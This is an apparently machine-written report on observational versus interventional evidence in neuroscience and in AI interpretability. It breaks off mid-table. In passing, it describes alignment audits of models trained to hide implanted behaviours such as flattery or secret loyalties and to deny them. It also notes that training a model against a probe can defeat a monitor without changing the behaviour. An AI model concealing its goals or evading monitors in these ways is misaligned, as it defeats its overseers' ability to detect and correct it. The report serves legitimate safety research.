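# Correlational and Interventional Evidence in Neuroscience, and What It Implies for Auditing AI Models

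## Observing a system and intervening on it

Neuroscientists learn what a part of the brain does in two ways. They can record its activity without altering it, while a person rests or performs a task, which yields observational evidence. They can also measure what happens when damage or electrical stimulation alters that part, which yields interventional evidence. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, can likewise read a network's internal activity or alter that activity and see what the network produces.

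Observing a system usually takes fewer resources and is safer than intervening on it, so researchers in both fields want to know how much observation reveals about the effects of intervention. For example, they want to know what they can infer about the effect of changing one part of a system from the fact that it is active together with another. Neurologists face this question when they use maps of co-activity to decide where to stimulate a patient's brain. AI safety researchers face it when they read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is deceptive or has goals its developers did not intend.

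### How scanners record the brain

Most whole-brain recordings in people come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026) explain the process in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*. More active neurons consume more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local vessels deliver more than the neurons need. Blood flow rises by 30–50%, while oxygen consumption rises by only 10–15%. The fresh blood flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, which distorts the scanner's magnetic field, so the local signal rises. The rise is small, typically 0.6–0.8% of the baseline, and peaks four to six seconds after the neurons respond. The scanner records this blood oxygenation level-dependent (BOLD) signal as a separate time series for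 each of many thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels.

The BOLD signal is an imperfect proxy for neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people who did mental arithmetic and recalled their own past, and measured oxygen consumption alongside the BOLD signal. In about 40% of the voxels where the BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. This can happen because the signal also depends on blood flow. Under a standard model of the signal, if consumption rises by 23% and flow by only about 5%, the signal falls by 1.3%. Rises in the signal were more trustworthy than falls, since average oxygen consumption rose across the regions where the signal rose but did not reliably drop where it fell. Researchers using fMRI therefore have to infer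 neural activity from an indirect signal before they can ask about causes.

### Functional connectivity, at rest and during a task

To study how regions work together, researchers compute functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two regions. For two time series x and y, *Mechanisms of hemispheric specialization* gives the usual formula, Pearson's correlation coefficient:

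r = cov(x, y) / (s_x · s_y)

Here cov(x, y) is the covariance of the two series, and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations. The coefficient is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relation. A high value can arise because x influences y, y influences x, each influences the other, or a third variable influences both, and the coefficient can be identical in all four cases.

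Using Pearson's formula to measure functional connectivity is a convention, and the resulting map depends on that choice. Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain* that functional connectivity is a statistical construct with no physical counterpart to check it against. They computed it with 239 statistics on the same 326 healthy young adults. The choice of statistic changed which regions were hubs, meaning those with the highest degree (the sum of a region's connections to all others). With most statistics, strong hubs appeared in visual, movement and attention networks. Statistics that first remove the influence of shared neighbours also gave prominent hubs in the default mode network, a set of regions that is most active when people turn their attention inward. The fit to the brain's anatomical wiring varied too,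 with the variance explained ranging from none to about a quarter.

Researchers can record connectivity while people perform a task or rest in the scanner. At rest, the correlations come from slow spontaneous fluctuations, below 0.1 cycles per second. The resting patterns are highly organised and, as Liu and colleagues note, comparable to the patterns of joint activation that tasks produce. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An atlas of trait associations with resting-state and task-evoked human brain functional*, divided the cortex into 360 areas, which makes 64,620 pairs, and analysed scans of more than 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The average maps were highly repeatable, with correlations between two separate groups of participants of 0.996 at rest and 0.994 during a task. Rasero, Betzel and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity in evoked responses does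 not imply similarity in macroscopic network states*, found that tasks with similar activation can have different patterns of correlation, so knowing which regions a task activates does not replace mapping connectivity.

Group averages are far more stable than individual measurements. When Zhao and colleagues compared two visits about two years apart, the group maps at rest agreed almost perfectly (0.997), while a single connection in one person correlated at only 0.37 on average between visits. This matters for anyone who uses a normative connectome to reason about one patient. A normative connectome is a reference table of functional connectivity averaged over many healthy people, and it precisely describes that average rather than any real person.

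### Ways of changing the brain

A lesion is damage to a limited part of the brain, from a stroke, an injury, surgery or an experiment. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, lesions have an advantage over scanning because they provide a causal link between the damaged location and the symptom that follows. But stroke damage follows the territories of blood vessels rather than being randomly assigned, so damage to one region tends to come with damage to particular neighbours. A researcher who compares patients can therefore attribute a symptom to the wrong region. *A framework for focal and connectomic mapping of transiently disrupted brain function* treats such confounding as a central obstacle to showing which regions are necessary for a function.

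Stimulation drives or disrupts brain tissue from outside, and clinicians can choose where to apply it:

- In direct electrical stimulation, a surgeon applies current to the exposed brain of an awake patient and watches for changes in speech, movement or thought. *Integrating direct electrical brain stimulation with the human connectome* ranks it as the most reliable way to find tissue that the patient cannot afford to lose.
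- Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) passes a current through a coil near the scalp. The brief magnetic field excites or inhibits the cortex beneath, and can produce what *Mesoscale Brain Mapping* describes as a "virtual lesion", a disruption that wears off.
- Deep brain stimulation works through electrodes that a surgeon implants. It has an established record in movement disorders, and it reaches circuits that TMS, as *A data resource from concurrent intracranial stimulation and functional MRI* notes, is too coarse to isolate.

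Some experiments combine stimulation with recording. *Causal Connectivity Maps Derived from Single-Pulse Interleaved TMS/fMRI* proposes alternating magnetic pulses with brain scans of the same person. Because researchers know where the pulse started the disturbance, they can infer the direction of influence when activity follows elsewhere, which they can't do from an ordinary correlation.

### The same tools in an artificial network

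A large language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one) and passes them to the next layer. Software can copy and overwrite these numbers exactly, without having to infer them from an indirect signal such as blood flow.

This report refers repeatedly to two tools for observing activations, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives linear and logistic regression as the typical forms. In the logistic case, the researcher collects activations h from honest and dishonest statements and fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for the dishonest statements and near 0 for the honest ones, where σ maps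 any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without such labels to reconstruct h as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total weight on the features, so most features stay at zero for any given token. People or other language models then read the passages in which a feature is active and name it.

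Ablation is the closest equivalent to a lesion. The researcher removes a component or a direction in the activations, sets it to zero, or replaces it with its average value, then checks what changes in the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output shifts toward that of the first run. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this on a network that classifies sounds, swapping the output of one module at a time to find which modules the label "vacuum cleaner" depends on. Each component needs its own run, so for large models researchers often estimate the effects from the local slope of the output instead. Steering resembles stimulation. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way, and often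 obtains that direction by subtracting activations on one kind of text from activations on its opposite.

All of these can be used in an alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has goals or habits that its developers did not intend. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) traces the term to Samuel Marks and colleagues, who trained a model with a hidden objective and then measured which techniques helped people to diagnose it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this work to 56 models. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and further training makes it less likely to admit the behaviour when asked. The auditor is another AI model, which can converse with the model under audit, read its activations with sparse autoencoders, or change them by steering. An audit can therefore combine observational and interventional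 evidence, and its conclusion depends on what each kind supports.

### Two small systems

A pair of invented systems, each with three parts, shows how far correlation and intervention can diverge.

In the first case, A drives both B and C. Suppose A has a variance of 1, and B and C each equal A plus independent noise of variance 0.25. B and C then each have a variance of 1.25. They share only A, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is a very strong connection by the standards of brain imaging. But holding B at a fixed value doesn't change C, because C receives no input from B.

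Head movement and breathing, for example, disturb the signal in many voxels at once, and Koc and colleagues warn that in resting scans this can be mistaken for connectivity. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the equivalent in a language model in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The activations at one layer may accurately predict whether the model will refuse a request because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

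In the second system, correlation misleads in the opposite direction. B is again A plus noise of variance 0.25, but now C = B − 1.25A, so C depends directly on B and A has an opposing effect. The covariance of B and C is the variance of B minus 1.25 times the covariance of B and A, or 1.25 − 1.25 = 0. Someone who only recorded B and C would therefore report no connection, yet raising B by 1 while holding A fixed raises C by 1.

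The correlation is exactly zero only because 1.25 was carefully chosen, but the underlying problem does not depend on an exact zero. With 1.5 in place of 1.25, the correlation is about −0.32, while raising B by 1 still raises C by 1. Opposing influences are common in systems that regulate themselves. In a house with a good thermostat, the heater's output bears little relation to the indoor temperature, yet switching the heater off in January still makes the house cold. A low coefficient can also result from the choice of measure. *Rethinking Measures of Functional Connectivity via Feature Extraction* shows two regions of the default mode network whose signals have a low Pearson correlation in one person but match more closely on measures that compare their frequencies.

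Observation could have given the right answer in both systems if the researcher had also recorded A. A regression of C on A and B together assigns B a coefficient of 0 in the first system and 1 in the second, which are the true effects. But recording more variables helps only if the researcher already knows roughly how they are connected, and this adjustment requires knowing that A is a cause. If, instead, B and C are unconnected, each with a variance of 1, and both feed into A, so that A = B + C + noise of variance 0.25, adjusting for A creates a correlation of −0.8 between B and C.

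### Four questions about a part

Much of the disagreement over such evidence comes from confusing four questions. Is the information present in a part of the system? Is that part necessary for some behaviour? Is it sufficient? Will acting on the part produce the intended result?

Probes and scanners can detect that a pattern is present in a system, but not whether the system uses it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this difference in latent reasoning models, which carry out intermediate steps as internal vectors ("latent thoughts") instead of written text. Earlier researchers had examined one such model, Coconut, as it solved puzzles about paths through a graph, and found what looked like a systematic search over the possible routes. Aswal and colleagues reproduced the pattern, then found it again in a control model that lacked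 the feedback loop supposed to carry out the search.

Testing whether a part of a system is necessary requires removing it. When Aswal and colleagues deleted the latent thoughts, Coconut's accuracy on the graph puzzles only fell from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the model could do without the part in which the search-like pattern had been readable. On arithmetic problems, the same deletion cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. These were small models built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but the contrast between the two tasks is clear, and no one could have predicted it from the recordings alone.

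Removal experiments can also be ambiguous. If damage to a region impairs speech, losing that region is enough to impair speech, but losing a different region might impair it too. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* makes this distinction. Removal experiments cause more trouble when either of two pathways can do a job alone, because removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

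To test whether a part is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers put the part's activity in place and see whether the behaviour appears. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem, then on another with a different answer, and patched the first run's latent thoughts into the second. They scored the result from 0, for no movement towards the first run's output, to 1, for full recovery of it. On the graph puzzles, patching in the thoughts recovered nothing. On arithmetic, patching in the full set of thoughts recovered more than patching any other part of the input in Coconut, although single thoughts recovered little. Even a score of 1 would show only that the thoughts are sufficient when the rest of the model is intact, and only for the kind of problem tested.

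The last question is practical, and answering the other three does not settle it. A linear probe can read a concept with high accuracy even when steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour, a mismatch that Joshi and colleagues describe as recurring. An intervention may also work but still be a bad idea because of its off-target effects, the changes it causes outside the part it was meant to test. *ObserverBench* (2026) focuses on this last question, evaluating whether an estimate of how a component works supports a particular action. Conversely, a good target for intervention may not be the source of the problem. Parkinson's disease kills cells in the substantia nigra, but surgeons commonly relieve its symptoms by stimulating a different structure, the subthalamic nucleus.

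### Three views of what observation is worth

Almost everyone in both fields accepts that correlation is not causation, but they disagree about how much observation can establish before an intervention or in place of one. One view is that observed networks are a usable guide to interventions. Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019) argue in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation* that a correlation narrows the set of likely causal models even though it cannot single one out. A second view is that only intervention shows what a system uses, so a readable pattern remains a hypothesis until someone has changed it and measured the effect. A third view, which draws on work such as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), is that interventions can also mislead, because backup pathways can hide the role of a part, and that a conclusion is safe only when several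 methods with different weaknesses agree.

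## The view that observed networks are a usable guide to interventions

People who hold this view argue that clinicians can use a map of functional connectivity to predict what stimulation or damage will do, and that a clinician choosing where to put an electrode needs a good prediction more than a full causal account. Much of their evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy. Before operating, surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and a neurologist sends current through each electrode in turn while the patient is awake and can describe what they notice.

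### What patients report during stimulation

*Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) analysed a decade of these sessions at Stanford, covering 1,537 cortical sites in 67 patients. A site was called responsive if stimulating it produced a movement or a change in the patient's experience, such as a flash of light, a tingling leg or a feeling of fear. It was called silent if nothing happened even when the neurologist raised the current towards the safety limit. In 116 sham stimulations, the neurologist pressed the same buttons but delivered no current. Patients reported an effect in only 11 of these, and five of the 11 came from one patient.

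The team then assigned every site to one of seven networks from a standard atlas based on resting scans of other people. About 37% of all sites were responsive, but the rate varied widely between networks:

| Network | Main role | Sites | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Movement and touch | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | Sight | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | Picking out important events | 210 | 50% |
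| Dorsal attention | Directing attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | Control during demanding tasks | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | Emotion and motivation | 195 | 24% |
| Default | Inward-directed thought | 419 | 21% |

The order closely follows the main gradient of functional connectivity, the axis along which regions' patterns of connection differ most. This axis runs from visual and somatomotor regions to the default network. Networks nearer the default end had a larger share of silent sites (r = 0.96 across the seven networks, and 0.82 in a finer atlas of 17). Fox and colleagues checked whether the differences arose because some networks need a stronger current or contain more insulated nerve fibre, but neither correlated with the response rate. With only seven networks, though, such a check can miss a strong relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with the current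 needed ran from −0.75 to 0.76.

Networks also predicted the type of effect. In the visual network, 87% of effects were visual, and in the somatomotor network, 89% were movements or bodily sensations. Across all networks and eight categories of effect, the association was λ = 0.312. On the usual interpretation of λ, guessing the effect from the network produces about 31% fewer errors than always guessing the most common effect.

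The forecasts were weakest at the default end of the gradient. Effects there were rare, and they were more varied and complex, including emotions and memories. This is a problem for clinical use, because implants for psychiatric illness aim to change moods and urges rather than produce simple movements. Some effects may have gone unreported, because a faint change in thought is harder to notice than a flash of light. Fox and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but they do not rule it out.

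A correlation of 0.96 between network averages also reveals little about a single electrode. Based on the study's counts, someone who guessed "silent" for every site would be right 62.7% of the time. Switching the guess to "responsive" in the somatomotor and visual networks, the only two where responsive sites outnumbered silent ones, raises that to just 64.9%. The networks are more useful for ranking sites. Given one responsive and one silent site at random, choosing the site in the more responsive network would identify the responsive one about 67% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%.

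Defenders can reply that clinicians need to rank possible sites, and networks help them do that. Moving an electrode from the default to the somatomotor network raises the chance of a noticeable effect from 21% to 55%, and few medical predictors do much better. In *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience*, an essay about the study, Fox argues that network architecture could help explain why implants in some regions have failed to help psychiatric patients, and that it has so far had little influence on where implants are placed. Fox also notes that the pioneers of brain stimulation had already found silent regions in the prefrontal cortex, so some of this pattern could have been predicted long before brain scanners existed.

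Network maps can also miss sharp differences between neighbouring areas. Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, studied the insula, a fold of cortex that Fox and colleagues had left out. At its front tip, stimulation produced no sensation at 81 of 93 electrodes. Yet activity rose more there than anywhere else in the insula when patients had to notice a rare image and hold back a mouse click. A researcher who used activity during the task to predict where stimulation would produce a sensation would have picked the least responsive part. The same study found that the tip strongly influences the rest of the insula, so the lack of sensation doesn't mean that the tip is idle.

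### How a pulse spreads

Besides recording what a patient reports during stimulation, researchers can send a single brief pulse into one site and measure the electrical response at every other electrode. This gives them a map of the site's influence, which they can compare with a map of its correlations at rest.

In *Identifying Brain Networks Using Single Pulse Electrical Stimulation*, Entz, Bickel and colleagues compared resting connectivity, measured in scans before surgery, with responses to electrical pulses in eight patients. Regions with stronger resting connectivity to the stimulated site gave larger responses, both within and across patients (p < 0.05), though statistical significance does not show how strong the relationship is. The match is surprising because the resting correlations come from fluctuations that take more than ten seconds per cycle, while the response to a pulse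 appears within half a second.

In *Local and distant responses to single pulse electrical stimulation*, Crocker, Ostrowski and colleagues (2021) compared resting brain connectivity with responses to electrical pulses at 104 sites in 11 patients. They estimated connectivity from five minutes of resting activity recorded by implanted electrodes, then correlated the pattern of connections with the pattern of responses for each site. The average correlation was 0.50, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future and is meant to reveal the direction of influence, did worse, at 0.34 to 0.38. Maps of the brain's physical wiring did best, at 0.68, in the eight patients who had the necessary scans.

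Distance inflates all these figures. Nearby regions tend to be active together, and they also respond more strongly to a pulse, so the two maps would agree to some extent even if connectivity carried no further information. Crocker and colleagues corrected for this with a partial correlation. If X is resting connectivity, Y the response and D closeness to the stimulated site, then

r(X, Y given D) = (r_XY − r_XD · r_YD) / √((1 − r_XD²)(1 − r_YD²))

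Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.5 and each correlates with closeness at 0.6. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22. In the real data, correcting for closeness substantially lowered every score, and physical wiring no longer had a significant lead. All but one of the measures still matched the responses better than chance, so connectivity helps predict responses beyond what distance alone predicts. A 2025 review, *Mapping the Epileptogenic Brain Using Low-Frequency Stimulation*, describes the correlation between resting connectivity and evoked responses as "fairly modest", which seems right.

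Solomon, Kragel and colleagues (2018), in *Medial temporal lobe functional connectivity predicts stimulation-induced theta power*, built the correction for distance into their test from the start. They stimulated 72 sites in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in 26 patients. In a separate session without stimulation, they measured coherence, which is how consistently activity at two sites is synchronized. Across the 72 sites, coherence predicted where stimulation would change theta power, the strength of the brain rhythm at 5–8 cycles per second (t = 4.18, P < 0.001).

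The prediction worked for stimulation sites in or near white matter, the bundles of fibre that link distant regions, but not reliably for the 32 sites in grey matter. Only 16 of the 72 sites gave a significant prediction individually, and 15 of those were in or near white matter. Surprisingly, stimulating hubs, the sites with the strongest overall connectivity, had no significant effect on theta power in the regions they were most connected to, whereas stimulating weakly connected sites did. Solomon and colleagues suggest that a hub may spread the disturbance too thinly.

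They also tried to predict the same changes from an fMRI atlas averaged over other people, the kind of map clinicians usually have. At the 50 sites where they could test it, the atlas did no better than chance (P = 0.87). The result comes from only one region, one rhythm and a weak current, but it counts against assuming that a map which predicts one effect of stimulation will predict the others.

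One remedy is to map each patient separately. Measurements of single connections in one person are unreliable from scan to scan, but whole networks may be easier to locate. In *Targeting intracranial electrical stimulation to network regions defined within individuals*, a 2025 preprint, researchers used fMRI to outline each epilepsy patient's networks, then stimulated sites at varying distances from them. Single pulses were more likely to evoke responses in a network when delivered near it, and longer trains of pulses near it were more likely to change related behaviour. As in the theta study, stimulation worked better in white matter. They infer that each network has a "sweet spot" that a clinician could find on the patient's own scan.

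### Different sites, one circuit

Defenders of the view also cite evidence from brain damage. Strokes in different places can cause the same symptom, which makes more sense if those places belong to one circuit than if each symptom belongs to one region. In lesion network mapping, researchers test this by looking up each lesion in a normative connectome and checking whether the lesions share connections that other lesions lack. The causal evidence comes from the lesions, since researchers use the correlations only to group them.

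If damage to a circuit causes a symptom, stimulation that relieves the symptom should act on the same circuit. Researchers tested this in depression by mapping circuits from 461 patients with brain lesions, 151 who received magnetic stimulation and 101 who had implanted electrodes, across 14 datasets. The three maps were more similar than expected by chance. When the researchers left out one dataset and built the circuit from the rest, a stimulation site's connection to that circuit predicted how well the treatment had worked.

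The argument is stronger where stimulation tests a specific location. Lesions that impair face recognition tend to be connected to the right posterior fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain. Stimulating this region distorts the faces a patient sees, while stimulating the matching region on the left, or one further forward on the right, does not. Lesions and electrical stimulation have different side effects and sources of error, so their agreement is harder to dismiss as an artefact of either method.

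However, the lesions are evidence that the network as a whole matters, and the region at its centre may never have been damaged in any of the patients. Someone still has to stimulate or damage that region to show that it matters, as researchers did for faces. All three depression maps also rely on a normative connectome, and any bias in it would make them more likely to agree.

This reasoning uses a probabilistic definition of cause, in which a factor is a cause if changing it, with all else equal, changes the probability of the outcome. Damage to the circuit can therefore cause depression without always producing it, just as smoking causes lung cancer in only some smokers. A reliable change in probability is a sufficient basis for choosing a treatment.

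### Prediction without a mechanism in AI

The corresponding argument in AI is that a readout of a model's activations is useful if it predicts behaviour on new cases, even if nobody knows how the model produces that behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar position in late 2025 under the name "pragmatic interpretability". The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and proposed judging methods by measurable progress on practical tasks.

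The clearest use is monitoring. A company that runs a language model cannot have people read every conversation, but the model computes its activations anyway, so applying a probe to them takes little extra compute. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 harmful and 999 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 12 is correct, but reviewers find 90 of the 100 harmful conversations by reading about 1% of the total. The probe would be just as useful to them if it detected a side effect of the harmful request instead of its cause.

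This claim is weaker than the one about brains, because Fox and Solomon used observation to predict the results of an intervention, whereas a monitor only has to predict what the model will do without one. In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, a monitor could rely on activations that merely accompany a refusal, but editing those activations might not stop the refusals.

The correlation may also break when users write in a new language or style, or when a developer trains the model to keep the probe's score low, because that training can change the side effect the probe detects without changing the behaviour. Someone who understands the mechanism is more likely to foresee such failures. Supporters of pragmatic methods can answer that frequent testing on new cases will reveal many of them, and that an incomplete account of the mechanism can also be wrong.

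### What the view has to show

In a fair test, researchers would record their forecast before the intervention and check it in patients whose data they had not used to build the map. Most of the evidence so far is retrospective, because doctors chose the sites for clinical reasons and researchers looked for the pattern afterwards. The forecast should also beat simpler predictors, such as the distance between two sites or the old division between sensory and higher cortex. A map for depression should predict changes in depression better than a map for another condition does. The view also implies that patients should recover better when doctors choose a target by connectivity than when they use a simpler rule, which randomised trials could test.

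The equivalent for a probe is to predict the model's behaviour in situations unlike the probe's training data, and to catch cases that someone reading the model's text would miss. An auditor who also wants to steer the model along the probe's direction has to test separately whether that works.

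## The view that only intervention shows what a system uses

Supporters of this view stress that a part can carry information the rest of the system never uses. The part may only receive a copy of it from elsewhere, or the information may be mixed with something else the system needs.

*Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) gives an example from vision. Experimenters can show both eyes the same pattern but reverse its contrast in one eye, so that a dot that is black to the left eye is white to the right. Neurons in the visual cortex respond consistently to the offset between the two patterns, which normally signals depth, yet the viewer sees no coherent depth. Someone recording from these neurons could read out a depth that the viewer does not perceive.

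### Monkeys judging moving dots

The best-known evidence comes from rhesus monkeys that watch a cloud of dots, some drifting in one direction and the rest jumping about at random. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Experimenters can make the task harder by reducing the share of dots that drift together. The activity of neurons in two brain areas correlates with the answer. In the middle temporal area (MT), more than 90% of neurons respond more strongly to one direction of motion than to its opposite. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), activity ramps up or down while the monkey watches, as if the neurons were adding up evidence for one of the targets.

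*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reports several tests of MT. In one, the researchers injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of it. The monkey then needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction, but only on the side of the visual field that the damaged tissue served. It could still judge the orientation of a stationary pattern as well as before.

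The researchers also stimulated MT with a weak current. Neighbouring neurons there prefer similar directions, so a fine electrode can excite a cluster that mostly signals, say, upward motion. They switched the current on in a random half of the trials at 62 sites in three monkeys. It significantly changed the monkey's choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of those the shift was towards the neurons' preferred direction. In one case the current had the same effect as making another 20% of the dots move together. Observation was a good guide here, because the preferred direction, known from recordings, almost always predicted which way a significant shift would go.

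Correlational evidence did worse when Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared the brain areas MT and LIP in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. They used choice probability to measure how closely each neuron's firing tracked the monkey's choice. If the monkey sees the same dots twice and chooses differently each time, the choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in its preferred choice, so 0.5 means no relation. They then injected muscimol, which temporarily silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing.

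| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (P = 0.16) |

Based on the areas' correlations with the choice, one would have expected silencing LIP to do more harm than silencing MT. The drug was clearly working in LIP, because when the monkeys could look at either of two targets freely, they chose the one on the affected side less often and their eye movements were less accurate. Silencing LIP caused only a small loss of sensitivity, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of roughly 9% to a gain of 2%, which rules out an effect as large as MT's but not a slight one.

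Katz and colleagues suggest that the LIP signal may be feedback from areas where the decision takes place, or a by-product of long training. If it is feedback, it correlates with the eye movement because the decision drives both. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* raises the possibility of feedback in two other areas, arguing that choice probabilities can come from signals sent back to sensory neurons.

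### Did the monkeys compensate?

Another explanation is that LIP does contribute, but other areas compensate when it is silenced. Katz and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of recovery within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they placed both targets on the affected side so that LIP in the other hemisphere would be less able to help. Performance again did not clearly change.

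Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find an effect. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in four monkeys, and analyzed the first 100 trials after the injection separately. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four became less likely to choose the target on the affected side. In the sessions with a clear effect, the monkeys initially got only about 60% of trials right when that target was correct, compared with 80–100% when the other target was correct.

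The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. A researcher who averaged over whole sessions, or tested only well-practised animals, could easily miss the bias. Jeurissen and colleagues also suspect that the dots in the earlier experiment were so easy to see that the monkeys had little need to accumulate evidence.

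These results make it likely that LIP takes part in such decisions but that monkeys can soon manage without it. As Jeurissen and colleagues write, "causation does not imply necessity". Newsome and colleagues saw monkeys recover from a small lesion to MT as well, though it took up to a week of daily practice. Recovery alone therefore does not show that an area was unimportant, which is one reason some researchers distrust interventions too.

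Still, the recordings did not show which area the monkeys could more easily do without. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports a similar pattern in rodents, where silencing parietal neurons that tracked decisions changed the animals' free choices but not their perceptual judgements. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes experiments that combine both kinds of evidence. They measure choice-related signals before and after silencing the local neurons, to separate the part of the signal that helps cause the choice from the part that only reflects it.

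### Selective units in image classifiers

In an artificial network, researchers can run the same test on single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this with networks that classify images. They first measured how selective each unit was, using an index modelled on one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

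Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then fixed units at zero and measured how much the network's errors increased. The rank correlation between selectivity and this increase was only 0.095 in a network that classifies handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in one that classifies small photographs, so more selective units in that network tended to matter less.

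*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that removing some units greatly reduces accuracy on particular classes even when overall accuracy barely changes. For instance, if a network has 1,000 equally common classes and removing a unit makes it get every image in just one class wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who intervenes can therefore miss a part's role by measuring the wrong behaviour. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews several more studies with conflicting results, and suggests that they may conflict because they all removed one unit at a time.

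### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, designed a test for information that is spread over many units. They studied BERT, an early language model that learned to fill in missing words, and asked whether it uses grammatical properties such as part of speech. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations h.
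2. Delete the direction w that the probe relies on, by replacing h with h − (w·h / w·w)w. The probe's score w·h is then always zero, so it can no longer tell one case from another.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too. Repeat until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Pass the altered activations to the layer that predicts words, and measure how far its accuracy falls.

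Deleting many directions would damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions for comparison. BERT's word accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Accuracy of probe | Always guessing the most common answer | Word accuracy after deleting the property | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |
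| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 13% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the effect of deletion was close to zero (p = 0.87).

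Six properties are too few to show that readability is unrelated to use, although people often cite this result as proof. The deletions also varied greatly in size. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove grammatical relations, and deleting that many at random was almost as damaging. Subtracting the damage from random deletion raises the rank correlation between readability and importance to about 0.58, which is still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

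The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since one clear counterexample refutes the inference from "readable" to "used". But in this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random deletion. BERT may therefore use this information only when the word is hidden.

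### Detecting and steering in newer language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers moved on to larger models and to the more practical question of whether the direction that detects a concept best also steers the model best. Often it does not. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Its detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Its steering score, from 0 to 2, combines another model's ratings of whether the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

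| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
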